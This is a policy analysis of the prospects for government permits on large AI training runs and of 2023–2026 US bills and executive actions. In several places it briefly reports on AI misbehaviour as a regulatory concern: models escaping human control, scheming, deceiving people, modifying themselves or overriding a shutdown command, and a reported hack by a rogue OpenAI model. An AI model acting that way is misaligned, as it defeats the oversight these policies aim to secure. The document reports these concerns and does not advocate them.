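# The chance that governments will require permits for large AI training runs, and how AI timeline forecasts treat it

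## What a training permit is and what would count as enacting one

A training permit is government approval that a developer must hold before starting a large AI training run. As of December 2026, none of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union requires one. Researchers and industry leaders have proposed permits since 2023, usually calling them licenses. Many of them worry that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control, and that someone could steal such a model before testing is finished. Whether a government will require permits before 2030 also matters to people forecasting when very capable AI will arrive, because a government that can refuse a training run can delay the resulting model.

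### Training runs, compute and thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers pass data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 such chips for a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely work at full speed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute in that 10^27 FLOP run. Training compute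 has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a fiftyfold increase takes a little under three years.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP.

Permit thresholds count operations, even though the worry is about what a model can do, mainly because training compute can be estimated before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can estimate compute while drawing up the budget, whereas tests of dangerous abilities require a trained model and user numbers exist only after release. An official who must decide before training starts therefore has little else to go on. Heim and Koessler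 add that capability tends to rise with compute, along regular curves called scaling laws. They also note that cost rises with compute, so a high threshold would not affect universities and small firms. Companies that rent out chips can check a developer's compute figures without seeing its secrets, and a developer who reduces compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

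Compute is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder as methods improve. Salvador (2024) notes in *Certified Safe* that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters had overtaken the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers are also moving compute from training to running finished models, which a training threshold does not cover. There is also disagreement about which compute to count. The preamble to the EU's act includes the later stages that refine a model before deployment, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent. This matters more under a permit than under a reporting rule, because the developer has to know which computation it may not begin without approval.

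Heim and Koessler, like the California group, conclude that a threshold works best as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. That is an argument against an outright ban on training runs above some number of operations. It is compatible with a permit if the threshold only determines who must apply and officials judge each application on its merits.

### Four instruments and one training run

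A developer planning a training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the 2023 US threshold, would have different obligations depending on which of four instruments the law contains. These are listed here from weakest to strongest.

**Notification duty.** The developer must tell the government about the run but does not have to wait for an answer. Executive Order 14110 worked this way. Companies above the threshold had to report planned and ongoing development, describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The developer in the example could start training the same day it sent its report. An official alarmed by the report could ask questions but would need some other legal power to do more.

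Under a **stop order**, the developer starts without asking permission, but the government can halt the run, or later withdraw the model, if it finds a danger. Officials alone are responsible for noticing the danger and acting in time. Belfield proposes that they halt runs that break set standards, such as unreported runs. As a practical means of halting runs, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, suggested that large computing clusters have a power cutoff that does not depend on a network. He believed that most data centers had none.

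Under **release approval**, the developer can train the model without permission and pays for the whole run, but may not deploy or sell the model until a regulator agrees. In Belfield's version, a regulator who is not satisfied can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Because the model already exists by then, staff can use it inside the company and a spy can copy it while the regulator decides.

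Salvador argues that a regulator able to order recalls already controls release and is "an approval regulator in all but name." This is partly right, since few firms would launch a product they expected the government to pull. But if an overworked agency fails to act, a developer can still release its model when the agency only has recall power, and can't when release requires approval.

**Training permit.** Here the developer needs a yes before the run begins. Salvador has worked out the fullest design, modeled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft, with an imaginary Federal AI Administration in charge. The developer first reports how much compute it plans to use. At 10^27 FLOP it is well over Salvador's line of 10^26, so the case goes to a board of agency officials and independent experts. The developer then files an application in five parts:

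- the model's design, training data and planned uses
- a timetable, with the number of operations for each stage
- predictions of how the model will perform at set points during training
- safety measures, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected
- proof that the data centers can withstand theft

The agency examines the predictions most closely and will probably refuse authorization if it isn't convinced that the reasoning behind them is sound. Once authorized, the developer may start training, but may have to pause if the model exceeds the predictions. Releasing the model requires separate tests and a second approval. Nuclear power in the United States also requires two approvals, one to build a reactor and another to operate it (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

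### How the idea developed

The comparison with drug and aircraft approval is older than the current models. Andrew Tutt published the law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* in 2017. Licenses for training in particular entered American policy debate in the spring of 2023. On April 17, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, published a personal list of twelve policy ideas. One was to require a license to develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), and another was to license large concentrations of advanced chips. He cautioned that none of the ideas was original, none had received enough scrutiny, and to his knowledge none was detailed enough to implement.

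A month later, the idea reached a much larger audience. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, but he preferred one based on what a model can do. His testimony is often cited as industry support for licensing, which it was, but it is weaker support for a training permit. "Any effort" might include training, but Altman described tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, and he said the scheme was meant for future systems, not current ones. The other two witnesses' proposals were further from a training permit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's.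 Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) proposed a license to deploy the riskiest models and, possibly, a separate one to develop them. Its case for the second was that a model can do harm before its official release, since it may be stolen or already in use inside the company, and that some models may never go on sale. As precedents, it cited the special certificate Americans need before testing an experimental aircraft, and the requirement that laboratories handling certain dangerous pathogens register, pass security checks and admit inspectors. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They wrote that it might be an excessive burden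 for the systems of 2023.

Most current proposals are called approval regulation, a term for any scheme in which a firm may not sell, or in some cases develop, a product until a regulator has approved it on evidence of safety. Salvador's August 2024 design is one example. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, consider separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and giving customers online access to it. They think that American courts would probably uphold such a scheme, but that Congress would have to pass a new law authorizing it. Advice for lawmakers has been more modest. The California group, working at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, concentrated on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

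### The test

A measure counts as a training permit only if it meets four conditions:

1. Approval is mandatory. A duty to inform the government is not enough, and neither is a voluntary scheme.
2. The developer needs the approval before training starts.
3. The requirement covers large general-purpose training runs.
4. The United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union enacts it before January 1, 2030.

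Any law that meets all four conditions also meets any three, so dropping one cannot lower the probability. There is reason to expect that dropping any one of them would raise it substantially.

Without the first condition, the answer would already be yes, because the 2023 US executive order required companies to report planned training runs.

Dropping the second condition would also count release approval, the first step in most designs. Salvador accepts that a first version of the regime might cover only release and add approval before training later, once models become more attractive to thieves. Belfield describes a progression from notification to risk assessment and finally to pre-approval of training. Anderljung and colleagues treat the development license as a possible supplement. If supporters of a training permit expect it to come after release approval, a legislature that adopts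 release approval by 2030 may well stop there.

The third condition rules out narrow laws. A permit required only for models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, for example, would affect few companies and meet less resistance, but it would not cover the run of 10^27 FLOP. The condition also rules out a threshold so high that nobody reaches it. Belfield thought the largest run might reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, so a permit that began at 10^30 would probably apply to no one before then.

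The date matters because approval regimes have tended to follow disasters. In 1938, Congress gave the FDA power to demand proof that a drug was safe before it could be sold, a year after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in the years after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. A longer window leaves more time for such a disaster to happen. If, for illustration, a training permit had a 2 percent chance of becoming law each year, the chance would be about 6 percent over three years and about 23 percent over thirteen.

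The fourth condition concerns when a law is enacted, not when its requirements take effect. A permit law passed in 2029 that takes effect in 2031 would count, although it would not have delayed any training runs by 2030. Forecasting questions and prediction markets have their own rules, called resolution criteria, for what counts as a yes. A market on whether the United States will "license AI" could therefore pay out on a law that does not meet the conditions in this section.

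### Two kinds of timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. A conditional forecast assumes something about the world, for example that no government slows development. An all-things-considered forecast is meant to include everything that could move the date, including regulation. The same person can consistently give a median of 2030 for the first and 2032 for the second, and a reader who mistakes the first for the second will think AI is closer than the forecaster does. A refused training permit can delay the date a model exists, which is the date most timeline forecasts are about, whereas release approval mainly delays public access.

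## American bills and state laws measured against the test

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed versions of all four instruments, and California and New York have passed laws covering the companies that train the largest models. The measure closest to a training permit is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The main measures, in order of date, are these:

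| Measure | Instrument | Threshold | Who decides | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developer license, timing left open | None set | New oversight body | Published outline |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan before training | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | The developer | Passed by legislature, vetoed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938 (2025) | Compulsory testing before deployment | Over 10^26 FLOP | Energy Department runs the tests | Referred to committee |
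| California SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure and incident reports | Over 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Disclosure and incident reports | Over 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Law |
| Data center moratorium, S.4214 (2026) | Ban on construction | None for training | Congress, by passing a later law | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R.9925 (2026) | Notification duty and outside assessment | Over 10^26 FLOP | The developer, after filing | Introduced |
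| House "kill switch" bill (2026) | Stop order | Models judged risky | Federal government | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R.10538 (2026) | Pause, then company charter and release approval | 10^25 FLOP, adjustable | New Department of AI | Introduced |

### From a licensing outline to disclosure laws

In September 2023, four months after Altman's testimony, the two senators who had led that hearing, Richard Blumenthal (a Connecticut Democrat) and Josh Hawley (a Missouri Republican), published an outline for a federal licensing law. Companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with a new, independent oversight body and obtain a license. To qualify, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The outline didn't specify whether a company needed the license before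 it started training or only before it sold a product, so it is unclear whether it described a training permit. It also had no compute threshold, and the senators never turned it into a licensing bill.

California's legislature got much further with a rule about training itself. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million and taking more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Before starting such a run, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The state attorney general would have received a copy of the plan but had no power to approve or reject it, so a developer with a poor plan could still have started training. If a violation then caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sued for up to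 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because of its threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. After the veto he turned to outside experts, which led to the California report on frontier AI.

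SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of that report's advice. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which Newsom had criticized, but drops the list of things a developer must do before training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

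New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a state law requiring permits would fail the four-part test, because the test applies to the United States as a whole. A California permit requirement could still slow training considerably, because many of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

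### Testing, notification and shutdown in Congress

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), which proposes testing instead of the licensing in their earlier outline. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the program would offer standardized and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an incident. The sponsors count loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming by the AI system among such incidents, according to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site.

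Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP could not deploy them without taking part in the program. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) gives the penalty for refusing as at least $1 million a day. This requirement is weaker than release approval, because a developer whose model did badly in the tests would still have met its duty by taking part. The requirement does not affect training, so a company could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP and use the model internally before the deployment rule mattered.

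The bill would require the secretary to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, within 360 days of enactment. The text on Congress.wiki also requires the program to develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The secretary could recommend training permits, but Congress would have to pass a second law to require them. The Senate referred the current bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and Legisletter records no later action.

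The House has a more detailed bill. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title dealt with frontier AI. In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill on the subject, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R.9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

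Section 4(k) of this bill is worded much like a permit requirement. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department and has paid a fee. But the statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and nothing about the planned model, its compute or its safety. A new Under Secretary for AI Security receives the statements and must publish a list of the companies that have filed, but section 4(k) gives that official no grounds for rejecting a filing. The developer of the 10^27 FLOP model could fill in the form, pay and start training. The section therefore creates only a notification duty, and a weaker one than Executive Order 14110's, which asked companies about the training run.

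The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained or begun training a frontier model, and a large developer has 90 days to file the form after it first qualifies. A newcomer could therefore be three months into its first such run, or finished with it, before section 4(k) applied. A Senate bill from late 2024 used a broader definition, which counted anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). A permit law would need a definition like that, because the duty has to apply to a company before the run starts.

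The FRONTIER Act also defines large developers partly by revenue. Over the previous three years, a company and its affiliates must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that trained very large models but sold almost nothing would meet the spending requirement but not the revenue requirement. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to file the statement. This exemption is odd if the worry is about models used inside a company. The bill addresses that worry elsewhere by requiring large developers to report to the Under Secretary every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use.

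The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an auditor, called an "independent verification organization," licensed by the Under Secretary. These auditors would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems. They would report to the government at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Catastrophic risk includes the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. An agency issuing training permits would need a similar standard and auditors with similar access, so the bill would establish part of what a permit system needs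 without requiring permits.

The fine for operating without a disclosure statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent a billion dollars. Other violations of the reporting rules can cost up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction to enforce these rules, which might halt an unregistered developer's run. The developer could presumably resume once it had filed.

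A day after the date on Obernolte's text, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a House bill that takes a very different approach. It would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The sponsors unveiled it after a hack by a rogue OpenAI model. Drug and aircraft approval also followed disasters, but this incident led to a proposal for a stop order instead of a permit. This suggests that lawmakers don't automatically respond to an incident by proposing permits, though one case doesn't show what they would do after a worse one.

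The data center moratorium (S.4214) would slow training by halting construction instead of requiring permits. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented it in March 2026 as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, nobody could build or upgrade AI data centers until Congress had passed AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people." A developer with enough chips already installed could still start a 10^27 FLOP run the day after it took effect. The moratorium would matter more for later runs, which need computing power that doesn't exist yet. It therefore doesn't count as a training permit requirement, but forecasters of AI timelines would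 have to take it seriously if it passed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced this bill on September 3, 2026. He and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on September 23 (H.R.10538 in the House). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" AI until a new cabinet department was ready to regulate it.

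*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of the superintelligence to be banned. One covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The new department would supervise the destruction of any such system.

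The word "match" makes the first definition unusually broad. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence generally means AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. The sponsors' summary covers both. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra is AGI, the summary's wording could make a model already on sale illegal. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) instead describes the definition as covering systems that beat humans in most domains, which would ban fewer systems.

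It is similarly unclear whether the bill would ban systems that show earlier warning signs or only monitor them. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Those include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification as something the department would watch for. The difference matters to developers because a ban on any system able to deceive people might rule out most capable models, whereas monitoring would let work continue. The sponsors' summary suggests a middle course, in which officials supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to override a shutdown command.

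As Stan explains, the bill would immediately pause advanced systems, which its section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took twice as many operations as the threshold, so the pause would stop runs far smaller than today's largest.

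The pause has no fixed end date and could be long. The FRONTIER Act would give an existing department 180 days to write its first regulations. A new department would also need a secretary, staff and a budget, and a president or Congress that disliked the law could prolong the pause by neglecting these steps. Meanwhile, the developer of the 10^27 FLOP model would have nobody to apply to. The pause by itself is therefore a temporary ban, and whether the bill also contains a training permit depends on what would follow the pause.

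Press accounts differ on what approval companies would need after the pause. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permitting process in which the department gives laboratories credentials to work on advanced AI. Roll Call describes rules under which a company submits a plan before development and gets final approval before public deployment. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), mentions only approval before deployment.

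Stan's account shows how these fit together. Once the pause ended, only companies holding a departmental charter could build or sell advanced AI. The charter covers the company, the development plan covers a particular model, and the final approval covers that model's release. The bill would therefore be both a permit to train and a release approval, though it can look like only one of these if an account leaves out the charter or concentrates on it.

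On this reading, the bill requires a permit for training. A company could not lawfully build an advanced system without a charter, and it would need the charter before it started. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP easily covers large general-purpose runs. The bill would therefore meet the first three conditions of the test, and it would meet the fourth if it were enacted before 2030.

This would be a looser permit than Salvador's, which covers each large run separately. A company that already had a charter might be able to file its plan and begin training. The government's control over a single run would then depend on whether officials could reject a plan, which the department would largely decide in its own rules. Those rules could make the charter a formality for established companies, or let the department use the plans to examine every run.

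According to Wilkins, the secretary would also have full authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology developed. The other bills allow less discretion. Under S.2938, the Energy Secretary could change the definition only through a rule that Congress approved, and under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Since better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, a threshold that can only go up will miss increasingly capable models. A secretary free to lower it could keep up with those improvements, but could also extend the charter requirement to much smaller companies without another vote in Congress.

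The penalties are the harshest of any measure in the table. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate or evade the bans and pauses, and compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," meaning legal dissolution. Employees could lose the right to work in the industry for 10 years, and laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their data centers and digital systems, as Wilkins reports. That access would help officials detect unreported training runs.

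### The arguments over the ban

The sponsors start from the companies' own promises. A September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely. It also quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. According to the release, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and the bill would make them do so. Sanders also told reporters that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced.

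This is a good argument for taking the decision away from the companies, but a weaker one for this bill. The companies promised to stop if they reached a certain level of danger, whereas the pause would begin on the day the bill became law, regardless of what any model could do. A stop order tied to dangerous capabilities would be closer to the promises. The sponsors would presumably answer that nobody can be trusted to recognize that level in time. Sanders warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and with harms of that size a regulator may not get a second chance.

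Casar added that letting companies set safety rules based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." Aircraft and drug approval support the point, but most such approval comes before sale, so it would justify requiring approval to release a model more directly than requiring a permit to train one. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

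Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The endorsements show that some people in the industry share the sponsors' fear of superintelligence, but they provide little evidence about how well a charter system would work.

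The main objection concerns China. If foreign developers kept training while American ones waited for a department to open, the United States could lose its lead without preventing superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. President Trump made the competitive argument at the United Nations that week, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that the United States is ahead. To address the objection, the bill would make an international ban US policy, to be pursued through negotiation and export controls. But the domestic pause would start immediately, regardless of the talks, so the objection would still apply while they continued.

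Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was a more sympathetic critic. He told Roll Call that the sponsors deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary." He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, likewise asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Their reactions suggest that some people who support regulating AI will not support a bill that begins by stopping it.

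Anthropic appears to have lobbied for a much narrower law. Futurism has reported that the company wanted the government to be able to shut down a model only if it was poised to kill more than 50 people. That power would fall far short of requiring every company to obtain a charter before it builds anything.

### How far the measures have got

Of the five federal bills in the table, only the Sanders-Casar bill would meet the first three conditions. None meets all four, because Congress hasn't enacted any of them. Neither chamber has passed any of the bills, and none appears to have won a committee vote. When the Sanders-Casar bill appeared, Fortune reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

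The states have done more, but with weaker measures. All three state measures in the table passed their legislatures. Governors signed the two disclosure laws and vetoed SB 1047, the only one of the three with duties that began before training.

The current Congress ends in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs.

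## Federal control of AI models without a new law

While these bills were pending in Congress, the executive branch gained a say in which models reach the public. Between June and August, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of a third, and wrote an unpublished procedure for reviewing later models.

### From Mythos to the August framework

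In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but didn't release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), traces the president's later order to that announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been letting a Commerce Department center test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

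Trump called off a planned May 21 signing of an order, telling reporters he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The abandoned draft provided for 90 days of government testing, which The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes as mandatory. The version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, makes testing voluntary and allows up to 30 days for it.

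Under section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers may ask whether a model they are working on will qualify. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," whom the company and the government choose together. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that public release could come more than 30 days after the government gets access, because the order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

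Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different law to require export licenses for two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export license for a particular activity. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offered to the public. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. It couldn't block only foreign users on short notice, so it switched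 off both models for everyone.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the requirement, he withdrew it altogether, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day of the exemptions, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release about 12 days later.

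The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies that saw it at a meeting on August 4 agreed to it, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports. Outsiders know about it mostly from people briefed on such meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, one source summed up the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean." The August 4 article also reports that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that during the 30-day review the developer would limit its own employees' access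 to the model and log everyone who used it.

The administration has since added more voluntary pledges, these about how companies govern themselves. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as continued self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

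### Voluntary review or licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. He accepts that no single step creates a licensing system, but says that in combination they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Other companies saw from the export controls on Anthropic what could happen if they refused a request, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to one. Conner also worries about favoritism. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's model while a competitor released its own.

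The criticism also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, and says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a license.

The administration says companies can choose whether to take part. The order uses the word "voluntary," and the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). This description of the order is correct, because a developer could ignore the framework without violating the order, and the order cites no statute that would let officials punish the company.

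Conner is more persuasive about how companies are likely to behave. After June, a developer had good reason to think that the government could take a model off the market within a day, so a request from the White House carried an implied threat. But there is little evidence for a lasting system, mainly one order that lasted 18 days and one launch that the government delayed by about two weeks. The Commerce letter is best described as a stop order, since it halted models that Anthropic had already released. The framework resembles release approval, except that a company can legally decline to take part.

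The Commerce letter conflicts with section 3(c) politically, and Conner sees a stark contradiction between them, but they are legally compatible. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Section 3(c) would therefore not stop a president from using another law to control training.

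### Applying the four-part test

None of these measures is a training permit. The June letter was mandatory, but it applied only to Anthropic and concerned access to models the company had finished training. The framework and the September commitments are voluntary.

The order comes closest to covering training when it refers to "models under development," which could include a model partway through its training run. But asking whether such a model will qualify is optional, and the developer can keep training while it waits for an answer. Officials also seem to want to see models later than that. On August 4, they encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release instead of early-stage ones, according to Axios. The developer of the 10^27 FLOP model from earlier sections could therefore finish its run before the government saw the model.

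The limit on employees' access during the review might still slow development a little, because a company that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments would lose some of that help for up to 30 days.

### Powers a president could use before training

A president who wanted to go further would probably start with one of three sets of powers. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, reviewed them in its 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It concluded that existing law could not support a full system for licensing the creation of frontier models, but might support parts of one.

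**The Defense Production Act**, a Korean War law, lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and it was the main basis for the reporting rule in Biden's Executive Order 14110. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department was requiring reports by January 29, 2024. This use of the power was unusual because the department had previously used it for one-time surveys of an industry, whereas AI companies had to keep reporting. Critics argued that a law about production could not justify restrictions. LawAI found their arguments weak, and nobody had sued by the time it wrote.

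Trump ended the rule without any court involvement when he revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than a year. The California and New York laws still use the order's compute threshold, and a president can't revoke state laws by executive order.

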